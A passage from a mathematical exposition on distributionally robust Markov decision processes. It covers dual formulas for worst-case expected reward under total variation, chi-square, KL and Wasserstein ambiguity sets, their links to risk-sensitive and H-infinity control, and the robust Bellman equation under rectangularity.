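With c = 10 the expression is 5.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.5, while c = 5 gives 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The expression is linear between neighbouring rewards, so the best c is always one of the rewards. A program can find this c by sorting the n rewards and making one pass through them, which takes time proportional to n log n. If the reward does not depend on the next state, the program needs to sort the next states by value only once for all rows of the kernel.

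Since min(X, c) equals c − max(c − X, 0), the formula can be rearranged into a familiar risk measure:

worst case = ε × (minimum reward) + (1 − ε) × (CVaR at level 1 − ε).

In the example, the CVaR at level 0.9 is 5, and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 is again 4.5. Kuhn and colleagues credit this identity to Jiang and Guan and to Shapiro.

### Chi-square

The chi-square divergence uses f(w) = (w − 1)², so it is the nominal variance of the weights. The change in expected reward is the covariance between the weights and the reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this covariance can't fall below −√ε times the standard deviation of X. The bound is attained by weights that fall linearly as the reward rises, provided none of them is negative. In that case

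worst case = mean − √ε × standard deviation.

For ε = 0.04 this is 5.5 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 4.8. The weights are about 1.31, 1.03 and 0.74, so the worst distribution is about (0.263, 0.514, 0.223). All three weights are positive, so the formula is valid. Evaluating it takes one pass through the outcomes.

The weight on reward 10 reaches zero at a radius of about 0.60, and beyond that the formula is too pessimistic. At ε = 1 it gives 2.0 because it assigns reward 10 a probability of −0.086, whereas the true worst distribution is (4/7, 3/7, 0), with a score of 2.14. Requiring nonnegative weights also restores monotonicity. The free lottery ticket that scored −2 under the mean minus one standard deviation scores 0 under the chi-square ball of radius 1, the same as no ticket. Ho and colleagues raise a similar objection to a fast method for robust MDPs by Derman and co-authors. The method's worst-case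 "probabilities" can be negative or fail to sum to one, which can make its policies too cautious.

The general dual handles every radius. For chi-square, f*(t) is max(t/2 + 1, 0)² − 1. Solving for θ by hand leaves

worst case = max over c of { c − √(1 + ε) × √E[max(c − X, 0)²] }.

At ε = 0.04 the best c is 23, and the expression equals 23 − 18.2 = 4.8. The expression is concave in c, so a simple line search finds the maximum, with one pass through the outcomes for each trial value of c. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) gives the same formula for losses, as one of a family of risk measures that raise the shortfall to a power p. CVaR is the member with p = 1. The chi-square ball corresponds to p = 2, so doubling a shortfall quadruples its contribution to the expectation under the root.

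### Kullback–Leibler and entropic value at risk

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, is Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), with natural logarithms. In the general form, f(w) = w log w − w + 1 and f*(t) = eᵗ − 1. For a fixed θ, the dual is

z − θε − θ( E[e^((z − X)/θ)] − 1 ).

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives z = −θ log E[e^(−X/θ)], which makes the last term vanish. Only one unknown remains:

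worst case = max over θ > 0 of { −θ log E[e^(−X/θ)] − θε }.

The first term is the entropic risk measure in reward form, which *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) describes as a worst case with a relative-entropy penalty. The worst-case distribution multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−x/θ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

A radius of 0.1 × log 1.5, or about 0.0405, keeps the arithmetic simple. The best θ is 5/log 1.5, or about 12.3, and the factors for rewards 0, 5 and 10 are 1, 2/3 and 4/9. Their nominal average is 0.2 + 0.333 + 0.133 = 2/3. The first term of the dual is θ log 1.5 = 5 and the second is 0.5, so the score is 4.5. Rescaling gives the distribution (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the same worst-case distribution as in the total variation ball. Since θ is about 12.3, increasing the radius by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.12.

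The objective is concave in θ, and evaluating it at each trial value takes n exponentials. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula directly in value iteration. For every state and action, the Bellman update replaces the average next value with the maximum over θ, so the planner never needs to compute the worst-case distribution.

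In finance this score is called the entropic value at risk, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced. In reward form, its value at level α is the largest value of −θ log( E[e^(−X/θ)]/α ) over positive θ. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (Delbaen, 2015) sets out that this is the KL dual with ε = −log α, so the radius of 0.0405 corresponds to a level of 0.96. The measure approaches the mean as α approaches 1, and the worst outcome as α approaches 0.

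At the same level, entropic value at risk is never higher than CVaR. If no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in the nominal model, then log(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most −log α for every outcome, and so is its average under q, which is the KL divergence. The CVaR envelope therefore lies inside the KL ball. In the example, at level 0.4, CVaR is 2.5 and entropic value at risk is about 1.0. Delbaen also shows that, under entropic value at risk, when two rewards rise and fall together, the score of their sum can exceed the sum of their scores. The two are equal under any fixed mixture of CVaRs, so no single mixture reproduces entropic value at risk.

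A KL ball of radius log 5, or about 1.61, contains the distribution that puts all probability on reward 0, so larger balls can't lower the score further. In an MDP, every row reaches this limit once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. Wang and colleagues show that the planner then considers only the worst path the nominal model allows.

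### Wasserstein

Phi-divergences ignore how similar the outcomes are. For a robot, ending up one metre from its target is a smaller error than ending up in another room, but total variation treats both errors alike. The Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account by using a distance d(i, j) between states. Suppose we turn p into q by moving probability between states, and multiply each amount moved from i to j by d(i, j). The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest possible sum of these products. For order k, we raise the distances to the power k and take the kth root of the smallest sum.

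Nature now chooses how much probability to move from each state to each other state, with a total budget of ε. Put a price θ on the budget. Each unit of probability that starts at i then goes to whichever state j has the lowest xⱼ + θd(i, j), and can stay where it is at no cost. The dual is therefore

worst case = max over θ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over j of (xⱼ + θd(i, j)) ] − θε },

where the expectation is over the starting state i. In general, each trial price takes about n² operations, because each starting state has n possible destinations.

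Suppose the states with rewards 0, 5 and 10 stand in a line, one step apart, and the radius ε is 0.1. The optimal dual multiplier is 5, which equals the steepest slope of the reward per step. With this multiplier, nature gains nothing by moving probability, so the expectation in the dual is the mean reward, 5.5, and the worst-case expected reward is 5.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 5.0. More generally, the mean minus ε times the steepest slope is a lower bound on the worst-case expected reward, and here the bound is exact. If the state with reward 10 were one step from the state with reward 0, nature could move a probability of 0.1 directly from the first to the second, and the worst-case expected reward would be 4.5.

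If any two distinct states are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 equals the total variation distance. The dual above then becomes the total variation formula with c = min X + θ.

### Coherence without law invariance

The Wasserstein score is the lowest expected reward over a fixed set of distributions on the states, so it is coherent. But it is not law-invariant in general, because its dual depends on the distances between states as well as on the nominal distribution of the reward.

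Suppose four equally likely states lie at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. One reward pays 10 at positions 10 and 11 and nothing elsewhere. Another pays 10 at positions 1 and 11 and nothing elsewhere. Both rewards therefore have the same distribution, an even chance of 10 or nothing. With a radius of 0.1, the first reward scores 4.89, because probability must move at least nine steps to get from a good state to a bad one. The second scores 4, because each good state is one step from a bad one. Kusuoka's mixtures of CVaR would have to give both rewards the same score, so they cannot represent this measure.

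Coherence also depends on which distribution the planner centres the ball on. If it is the distribution of the payoff itself, with distance measured in units of reward, nature can lower every payoff by ε, and the order-1 score is the mean minus ε. A sure reward of 0 then scores −ε, which violates positive homogeneity.

### Next states with nominal probability zero

If we add a fourth state to the example, a crash that pays −20 and has nominal probability zero, the score under KL or chi-square stays the same. Giving probability q to an outcome of nominal probability p adds p f(q/p) = q f(w)/w to the divergence, where w = q/p. For both divergences, f(w)/w grows without limit as p shrinks to zero, so even a tiny probability of a crash would put the distribution outside the ball. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes this argument and concludes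 that such balls leave out too many relevant distributions.

The omission matters when the nominal model is estimated from counts. A next state with a true probability of 0.05 has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 trials. Its estimated probability is then zero, and no KL or chi-square ball of any radius protects against that state.

For total variation, whether the worst case can include states with zero nominal probability depends on the definition. The ratio f(w)/w tends to 1/2 as w grows, so putting probability on such a state adds only a finite amount to the distance. With radius 0.1, the worst case moves probability 0.1 from reward 10 to the crash, and the score falls to 2.5. But much of the literature uses what Kuhn and colleagues call the restricted ball, which excludes distributions that put probability on outcomes the nominal model rules out. With the restricted ball, the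 score remains 4.5. In the mixture formula, the unrestricted version takes the minimum reward over all states, while the restricted version takes it only over those with positive nominal probability. The unrestricted version is not law-invariant either, since changing the payoff of the crash changes the score but not the nominal distribution of the reward.

Reversing the KL divergence also changes which supports the ball allows. In the ball Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ ε, nature can give unseen states a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−ε), but it can't remove any outcome that has positive nominal probability. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used this likelihood set for robust MDPs. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defines phi-divergence balls only for functions f that grow faster than linearly, which excludes the reversed divergence and total variation, but it describes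 this restriction as a matter of convenience.

The worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball can put probability on an unseen state if the state is near enough. If the crash lies one step beyond the state with reward 0, the worst case puts 0.1 of probability there and the score drops from 5.0 to 3.5. If the crash lies ten steps beyond, moving probability there uses too much of the ball's radius for the damage it does, so the score stays at 5.0.

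Balls also differ in which transitions they let nature remove. In the example, nature can make reward 10 impossible only if the KL radius is at least −log 0.7, or about 0.36. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) studies the long-run average reward, which can depend on the starting state if some states cannot be reached from others. For KL balls, the paper assumes that the nominal model connects the states and keeps the radius small enough that nature cannot remove any transition. For total variation and Wasserstein balls, any positive radius ensures that the optimal worst-case average is the same from every starting state.

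### Choosing the distance and the radius

With the radii below, all four balls give the original rewards a score of 4.5, but their scores for other rewards differ. The last column adds the crash state one step beyond the state with reward 0 and uses the unrestricted total variation ball.

| Ball | Radius | Rewards 0, 5, 10 | Rewards 0, 10, 10 | Rewards 0, 5, 10 and unseen crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
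| Total variation | 0.100 | 4.5 | 7.00 | 2.5 |
| Chi-square | 0.082 | 4.5 | 6.86 | 4.5 |
| KL | 0.041 | 4.5 | 6.79 | 4.5 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.200 | 4.5 | 6.00 | 1.5 |

Matching two balls on one reward therefore does not make them interchangeable. Value iteration changes the next-state values at every update, so the balls would soon give different worst-case values even if they agreed at the start.

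The likely source of error is the best guide to choosing a distance. Total variation suits faults that replace the usual outcome with an arbitrary one a small fraction of the time. Kuhn and colleagues connect it to Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction of the data comes from an unknown source. The likelihood set suits errors in probabilities estimated from counts, because it contains exactly the distributions that give the observed data at least a chosen likelihood. A Wasserstein ball suits small displacements, such as a robot slipping slightly further than its simulator predicts, but only if the distance between states reflects how easily one is mistaken for the other. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* reports a numerical test in which the worst-case distributions from the Wasserstein ball looked more realistic than those from the reversed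 KL ball. The test covers only one problem, and the Wasserstein ball would have no such advantage if the distance between states came from an arbitrary numbering.

Computation is a weaker reason to prefer one ball over another, since all four duals need only a short search. Ho and colleagues report algorithms for 1-norm, 2-norm and phi-divergence sets that run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, even when the actions in a state share one budget. These algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary value iteration.

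The same numerical radius can define ambiguity sets of different sizes, depending on the distance and how it is scaled. Some authors measure the 1-norm distance Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ| without halving it, so a radius of 0.1 lets only 0.05 of probability move and gives a score of 5.0 instead of 4.5. The family of divergences in Lu and colleagues includes half the chi-square divergence, and a radius of 0.04 then gives 4.51 instead of the 4.8 given by the full chi-square divergence. KL is also close to half the chi-square divergence when the radius is small, so a KL radius of 0.02 gives about 4.8. A Wasserstein radius depends on the unit of length, and its effect also depends on the order. A radius of 0.1 gives 5.0 at order 1 and 5.45 at order 2.

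When data cannot set the radius, it has to be chosen by judgement, which is easier with some distances than others. A total variation radius of 0.1 means that no event's probability is wrong by more than 0.1, which an engineer can discuss directly. A KL radius of 0.0405 is harder to interpret, and the planner may have to choose it by looking at which distributions the ball contains.

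## Results from robust control: exponential cost and a penalised opponent

Control engineers arrived at a worst-case expectation while looking for controllers that avoid large costs under a known model. They found that these controllers also guard against errors in the model. This section follows control theory in using costs instead of rewards, so the planner minimises and nature maximises.

### Exponential cost

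The classical control problem has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost C and Gaussian noise, and the controller minimises E[C]. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, minimised the expected value of e^(θC) instead. When θ > 0, the exponential weights large costs more than proportionately. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalised this work and showed that the controller can still estimate the state from noisy measurements with a version of the standard Kalman filter.

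A logarithm turns the criterion back into units of cost without changing the ranking of policies:

ρ(C) = (1/θ) log E[e^(θC)].

This is the entropic risk measure in cost form. It approaches the mean as θ falls to zero. For a normally distributed cost with mean μ and variance s², it equals μ + θs²/2, so θ sets the weight on variance. In the dual of the KL ball, θ was the penalty coefficient on divergence, but here that coefficient is 1/θ, so a larger θ means more caution.

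### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

The penalised form of the entropic risk measure, mentioned above for KL balls, is known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. In terms of costs it is

(1/θ) log E[e^(θC)] = max over q of { E_q[C] − KL(q, p)/θ },

where KL(q, p) is the KL divergence of q from the nominal distribution p. The proof needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Let M = E[e^(θC)] and let q* be the distribution that multiplies each nominal probability pᵢ by e^(θcᵢ)/M, where cᵢ is the cost of outcome i. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

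KL(q, q*) = KL(q, p) − θE_q[C] + log M.

The left side is at least zero, so (1/θ) log M is at least E_q[C] − KL(q, p)/θ for every q. The two are equal when q = q*, so q* is nature's best choice.

Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, rearrange the formula into a guarantee. If the true distribution is q, then

E_q[C] ≤ ρ(C) + KL(q, p)/θ.

The planner can compute the first term from the nominal model alone and doesn't have to fix a set of possible models in advance. The second term grows with the nominal model's error, so the guarantee weakens as the true model moves away from the nominal one. The formula also gives a closed form for other problems with a KL penalty. *InFlow* (2026), a method for planning seasonal energy storage, uses it for both the choice of controls and the transition probabilities.

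### The breakdown point

Let x be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the cost be x²/2. Multiplying the normal density by e^(θx²/2) leaves an exponent of −(1 − θ)x²/2. For θ < 1 the integral is 1/√(1 − θ), and the risk-adjusted cost is

ρ = −log(1 − θ) / (2θ).

Nature's best choice is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(1 − θ).

| θ | Worst-case variance | Expected cost under it | Penalty | Risk-adjusted cost |
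|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.307 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 3.721 | 1.279 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 47.674 | 2.326 |
| 1 or more | no maximum | no maximum | no maximum | infinite |

Raising the variance by 1 adds 0.5 to the expected cost and, when the variance is already large, almost 1/(2θ) to the penalty. Once θ reaches 1, the penalty grows more slowly than the expected cost, so nature gains from every further increase in variance. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* give Whittle's name for this point, "neurotic breakdown", because the planner is so pessimistic that the known statistics of the noise no longer reassure them.

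Breakdown, where the expected exponential cost becomes infinite, cannot occur in a finite MDP with a finite horizon because the total cost is bounded. It can occur if the process may run indefinitely without discounting. Suppose each step costs 1 and the process continues with probability 0.9 after each step. The expected total cost is 10, but the expected exponential of θ times the total cost is infinite once θ reaches about 0.105, where 0.9e^θ = 1.

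### How the controller changes

Suppose a planner observes a deviation x from a target and applies a correction u. The system then moves to x + u + w, where w is noise with mean 0 and variance σ², and the cost is u²/2 + (x + u + w)²/2. The planner minimises the expected cost by choosing u = −x/2 whatever the variance, as if there were no noise. Engineers call this property certainty equivalence.

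Under the exponential criterion, with θσ² < 1, the risk-adjusted cost is

u²/2 + (x + u)² / (2(1 − θσ²)) + a term that depends on neither x nor u,

and the best correction is u = −x/(2 − θσ²). At θσ² = 0.5 the planner corrects two thirds of the deviation instead of half. As θσ² approaches 1, the planner corrects nearly all of it. Jacobson found the same pattern in general: the controller stays linear, but it depends on the covariance of the noise, so certainty equivalence fails.

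Whittle restored a modified version of certainty equivalence. The planner replaces the random noise with the value of w that maximises the cost minus w²/(2θσ²), then chooses the best correction against it. With x = 1 and θσ² = 0.5, the solution is w = 1/3 and u = −2/3. An ordinary planner who believed the noise had mean 1/3 would also choose u = −2/3. The cautious controller is therefore optimal for a pessimistic model. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) derives this equivalence for a general class of continuous-time problems, under a condition that lets the planner and nature exchange the order of their choices.

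### Disturbances without probabilities

H-infinity control treats the disturbance as an unknown signal with no probability distribution, and the designer limits how much the system can amplify it. A system has gain at most g if, starting from rest, the energy of its output never exceeds g² times the energy of the disturbance.

Whittle's replacement problem contains the same condition. If x and u are zero, nature's objective is w²/2 − w²/(2θσ²), which is never positive when θσ² ≤ 1. The penalty coefficient 1/(θσ²) therefore acts as the squared gain g². A larger θ requires a smaller gain, and at the breakdown point the required gain reaches the lower limit of what the system can achieve.

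Many controllers may meet the same gain limit. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, characterised all of them and showed that the steady-state risk-sensitive controller is the one that maximises an entropy (an integral over the system's frequency response, not a KL divergence). The risk-sensitive controller is derived for Gaussian noise, but it therefore also has a guarantee against arbitrary disturbances of bounded energy.

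Dupuis and colleagues extend the guarantee to noisy, nonlinear systems. If the long-run risk-sensitive cost is finite, the average output power is at most g² times the disturbance power, plus a constant. They use this bound to prove that a system remains stable under limited model errors in the drift, the systematic part of the motion. The squared error may grow in proportion to the squared state, as long as g² times the constant of proportionality is below 1. With g = 2, the system remains stable if the drift error is less than half the size of the state, plus a fixed amount. Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, connect robust and risk-sensitive control for systems with finitely many states by letting the noise shrink to zero.

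The KL penalty also leaves a gap in this protection, because in a diffusion nature can change the drift but not the volatility. In the scalar example, doubling the variance gives a divergence of only 0.153 for a single draw. But if a model draws fresh noise a thousand times a second, the divergence grows by 153 every second, and in continuous time it is infinite. Hansen and colleagues accept this restriction because they want alternatives that are hard to tell apart from the nominal model in a finite record. For engineers who cannot measure the volatility well, Dupuis and colleagues recommend starting from a nominal model broader than a diffusion.

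### Splitting the penalty into steps

Over several periods, nature's distribution covers whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum. Averaging it under q gives the chain rule for KL:

KL(q, p) = E_q[ sum over t of the KL divergence between the two next-state distributions at step t, given the past ].

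A penalty on the whole trajectory is thus a sum of penalties on single steps. The exponential splits in the same way, because e^(θ(c + C′)) equals e^(θc) times e^(θC′) for a present cost c and a future cost C′. Without discounting, the best risk-adjusted cost from state s therefore satisfies

v(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (1/θ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) e^(θv(s′)) }.

For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether a process ends at no cost or goes on to a second fair coin, which costs 0 or 2. Let θ = log 2, so e^(θC) = 2^C. The second coin has risk-adjusted cost log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32, and the value at the start is log₂ 1.75, or about 0.81. Applying the formula once to the three possible trajectories gives the same starting value. Nature raises the probability of reaching the second coin to 5/7 and the probability that this coin costs 2 to 4/5. The divergences of the two steps are 0.095 and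 0.193. Under Nature's choice, the process reaches the second step with probability 5/7, so the total divergence is 0.095 + (5/7) × 0.193, or 0.233, which equals the divergence between the two distributions over trajectories.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, stated this result for finite-horizon MDPs. His paper also treats iterated coherent risk measures, but his second main theorem concerns exponential utility. It establishes that minimising E[e^(θC)] gives the same optimal action in every state as the robust problem

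minimise over policies the maximum over q of { E_q[total cost] − (1/θ) E_q[sum of one-step KL divergences] }.

Nature may choose any next-state distribution that gives no probability to states the nominal model rules out, and only the penalty limits how far that distribution departs from the nominal one. The printed theorem weights the penalty by θ instead of 1/θ, which is inconsistent with Osogami's own definition of the entropic risk measure. In the scalar example at θ = 0.5, the printed weight would make the answer infinite instead of 0.693.

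Osogami extends the theorem to random immediate costs. The planner also applies the entropic risk measure to each immediate cost, and nature can then distort the cost distributions, subject to a further KL penalty. The equivalence helps with computation because the robust problem looks hard to solve directly, while dynamic programming solves the risk-sensitive problem, with a log-exponential average in place of the ordinary one.

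### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ, the cost at step t enters the exponent as θγᵗc. The recursion still works, but the planner's risk parameter is multiplied by γ at every step. If θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it falls to 0.17 after ten steps. The best action therefore depends on the time step as well as the state, and the planner becomes almost neutral to risk in the distant future. Later costs count for less while nature's penalty per unit of divergence stays the same, so nature eventually gains almost nothing from distortions.

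Hansen and Sargent avoided this in 1995 by applying the risk adjustment afresh to the continuation value at each step:

v(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (γ/θ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) e^(θv(s′)) }.

In this version, the penalty on a later distortion is discounted at the same rate as the later costs, so θ stays constant and the planner can use a stationary policy. However, v is no longer the entropic risk of the total discounted cost.

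Discounting the penalty also changes which models nature can choose without making the penalty infinite. A small distortion repeated forever has an infinite total divergence but a finite discounted one. If the undiscounted total is finite, the differences between the two models must fade, so a planner need not fear a permanent error. Hansen and colleagues discount the divergence partly to keep permanent errors among the possibilities, since a planner who discounts the future may not use the model long enough to detect them.

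Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) report in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* that Su and co-authors (2025) studied entropic risk for total undiscounted reward, which they judged preferable to discounted reward in many domains. For processes that never end, researchers use the long-run growth rate of the expected exponential. *'Controlled' versions of the Collatz–Wielandt and Donsker–Varadhan formulae* (Arapostathis and Borkar, 2019) gives a version of the Donsker–Varadhan formula for this rate that includes the choice of actions.

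### A penalty weight or a radius

Hansen and colleagues compare the penalty with a hard limit, KL(q, p) ≤ ε. (Their θ is the price of divergence, or 1/θ in the notation here.) Let V(θ) be the lowest penalised cost that any policy achieves. The lowest worst-case cost over the set of radius ε is then

min over θ > 0 of { V(θ) + ε/θ }.

In the scalar example with θ = 0.5, nature chooses a distribution with a divergence of 0.153. If the radius is set to 0.153, nature chooses the same distribution, and the worst-case cost is 0.693 + 0.307 = 1. Whenever the constrained problem has a solution at a positive radius, some penalty weight gives the same solution. To match a radius to a given weight, Hansen and colleagues also assume that the order in which the planner and nature choose does not matter.

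That assumption can fail when the planner has only a few actions. Suppose the planner must choose between a safe action with a sure cost of 0.5 and a risky action whose cost is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At θ = 0.8 the risky action has a penalised cost of 0.4, so the planner takes it. Nature's distortion of that action has divergence 0.32. But the risky action's worst-case cost over the set of radius 0.32 is 0.8, so under that criterion the planner would take the safe action.

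Even when a penalty matches a radius, the match holds for only one starting state. In the correction problem with σ² = 1 and θ = 0.5, nature's divergence is 0.153 + x²/18, which is 0.153 at x = 0 and 0.653 at x = 3. At x = 3, a planner who keeps the penalty fixed chooses u = −2, while one who keeps the radius fixed at 0.153 chooses about −1.75, because that radius excludes the larger distortion nature would choose under the penalty. Both planners choose no correction at x = 0, so a test at that state would not reveal the difference.

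The same thing happens over time. Suppose nature has a single KL budget for the whole horizon, and the first step can lead to x = 0 or x = 3 with one correction still to make. By the chain rule, the budget must cover the first step's divergence plus the expected divergence afterwards. With a constant penalty per unit of divergence, nature keeps 0.153 for x = 0 and 0.653 for x = 3. Hansen and colleagues recover the penalty policy from the constrained problem by treating the remaining budget, which they call continuation entropy, as an extra state variable. A robust MDP with a fixed KL ball in each row poses a different problem, because it resets the radius to the same value in every state.

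*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) relates the long-run exponential criterion to the worst average cost when nature's expected divergence per step stays below a bound. Because the bound applies only to the average, nature can concentrate its distortions in the states where they do the most harm.

A weight or a radius is hard to choose by intuition. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent use detection error probabilities, the chance that a statistician would confuse the worst-case model with the reference model in a sample of realistic length. If the worst-case model shifts the mean of standard normal noise by 0.2, a statistician who has 100 observations and picks the more likely model will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. A planner could reasonably worry about such a model. If the error rate were close to zero, the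 data would already have ruled out the worst case, and θ would be too high.

### Why no fixed set gives the entropic measure

The entropic measure is not homogeneous, because doubling the cost has the same effect inside the exponential as doubling θ. In the scalar example at θ = 0.5, the risk-adjusted cost is 0.693 for x²/2 but infinite for x². For x²/4 it is 0.288, which is less than half of 0.693. The measure is therefore not coherent, so no fixed ambiguity set can reproduce it for all costs.

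For any cost with a finite score, the distribution nature chooses lies on the edge of some KL ball, but the radius depends on the cost. It is 0.153 for x²/2 and 0.023 for half that cost. A planner who instead fixes the radius and chooses θ for each cost gets the entropic value at risk, which is coherent. Economists call preferences variational when they use a penalty in place of a fixed set. Hansen and Miao (2018) treat KL penalties as a special case in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*.

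Because the exponential cost criterion is not homogeneous, θ must be rescaled when it is reused on a problem with different cost units. A value tuned on costs in thousands of dollars must be divided by 1,000 when the costs are in dollars. Otherwise the planner becomes far more cautious, and θ may pass the breakdown point. The radius of a KL ball has no units, so it does not need rescaling.

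## Fixed-point theorems: the robust Bellman equation under rectangularity

Unlike an exponential cost, the worst case over a fixed ambiguity set generally does not split into single steps. Here the planner again maximises reward and nature minimises it. If nature commits to one kernel for the whole horizon, its choice in one state can restrict its choice in another, and then the planner can't solve the problem one step at a time. Rectangularity removes these restrictions and yields a Bellman equation, stationary optimal policies and efficient algorithms.

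### Recognising a rectangular set

For a kernel P, let P(s, a) be the row of next-state probabilities for action a in state s, and let P(s) be the block of all rows for state s. An ambiguity set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of sets 𝒫ₛ, one for each state, and sa-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product of sets 𝒫ₛₐ, one for each row. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, with each 𝒫ₛ equal to the product of the sets 𝒫ₛₐ over all actions a.

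By Grand-Clément's test, a set is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every kernel formed by taking the blocks of some states from one kernel in the set and the remaining blocks from another. The same test with single rows instead of blocks identifies sa-rectangular sets. When a few parameters describe the kernel, it is quicker to check that no parameter affects more than one state and no constraint links the parameters of different states, which is sufficient for s-rectangularity.

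| Ambiguity set | s-rectangular | sa-rectangular |
|---|---|---|
| A separate interval for each action's chance of success | yes | yes |
| A ball of fixed radius around each row | yes | yes |
| In one state, a₁ succeeds with unknown probability p and a₂ with 1 − p | yes | no |
| A budget for each state, shared by its actions | yes | no |
| The same unknown p in two different states | no | no |
| A limit on the likelihood of a whole observation history | no | no |

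The last set is not rectangular because the log-likelihood of a history is a sum over all rows, so a poor fit in one state leaves less room for a poor fit in the others.

The 2005 theory of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui covers sa-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément points out that Satia and Lave had already used these sets in 1973. Le Tallec studied s-rectangular sets in a 2007 thesis, calling them "state-rectangular", and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave them their current name in 2013. The larger s-rectangular class matters when a common cause links the actions. If one unknown fact makes a₁ fail and a₂ succeed, an sa-rectangular set also includes the case where both fail.

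### Evaluating a policy: an MDP played by nature

Fix a stationary policy π, which takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Given a guess v at the values, nature's best one-step reply produces the update

Nv(s) = min over P(s) in 𝒫ₛ of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ],

with the sum running over actions a and next states s′. The sets are compact, so the minimum exists.

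The operator N is a contraction, by almost the same argument as for the ordinary Bellman operator. If two guesses differ by at most c in every state, their one-step values under any fixed block differ by at most γc, and so do the minimums of those values over blocks. N therefore has exactly one fixed point, which we call w.

The argument first needs rectangularity here, to show that w is the return of π under some kernel in 𝒫. In each state, we choose a block that attains the minimum at w. Because 𝒫 is a product, the chosen blocks form a single kernel P in 𝒫, which attains the minimum in all states at once. Then w satisfies the ordinary evaluation equation for π under P, so w is the value function of π under P.

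No kernel in 𝒫 gives π a lower value than P does, from any starting state. For any P′ in 𝒫, the one-step update of w under P′ is at least w, because N takes the minimum over all blocks. Repeating this update never lowers the values, and they converge to the value function of π under P′. That function is therefore at least w, the value function of π under P, in every state.

Policy evaluation is thus an ordinary MDP in which nature is the decision maker. The states are the same, nature's action in state s is a block from 𝒫ₛ, and its reward is the negative of the planner's expected reward. A stationary deterministic policy for nature chooses one block per state, so it is the same thing as a kernel in 𝒫. The ambiguity set need not be convex here because an ordinary MDP can have finitely many actions.

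Without rectangularity, N still has a fixed point, but the minimising blocks may not all come from the same kernel in 𝒫. The fixed point is then the worst-case value over the s-rectangular hull of 𝒫, which may be lower than any value nature can achieve with 𝒫 itself.

### The saddle-point theorem

To find the best policy, the planner also optimises at each step. The robust Bellman operator is

Tv(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over P(s) in 𝒫ₛ of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ].

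A maximum over action probabilities can't widen the gap between two guesses, so T is a contraction as well. Let v⋆ be its fixed point. The theorem states that if 𝒫 is s-rectangular, compact and convex, then:

- some stationary policy attains the best worst-case return from every starting state, and v⋆ gives that return;
- policies with memory can't guarantee more;
- the value is the same whether the planner commits to a policy first or nature commits to a kernel first.

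For fixed v, the one-step expression is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the block P(s), and both range over compact convex sets. The minimax theorem therefore lets us exchange the maximum and the minimum in each state. We cannot apply it directly to the whole return, which is in general neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel.

Let π⋆ be a policy whose action probabilities attain the max-min at v⋆ in every state, and let P⋆ consist of blocks that attain the min-max at v⋆ in every state. By rectangularity, P⋆ is a kernel in 𝒫. When the planner follows π⋆, nature's MDP has value v⋆, so π⋆ guarantees the planner at least v⋆. Under P⋆, v⋆ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy of any kind achieves more than v⋆. The two bounds are equal, which proves all three statements.

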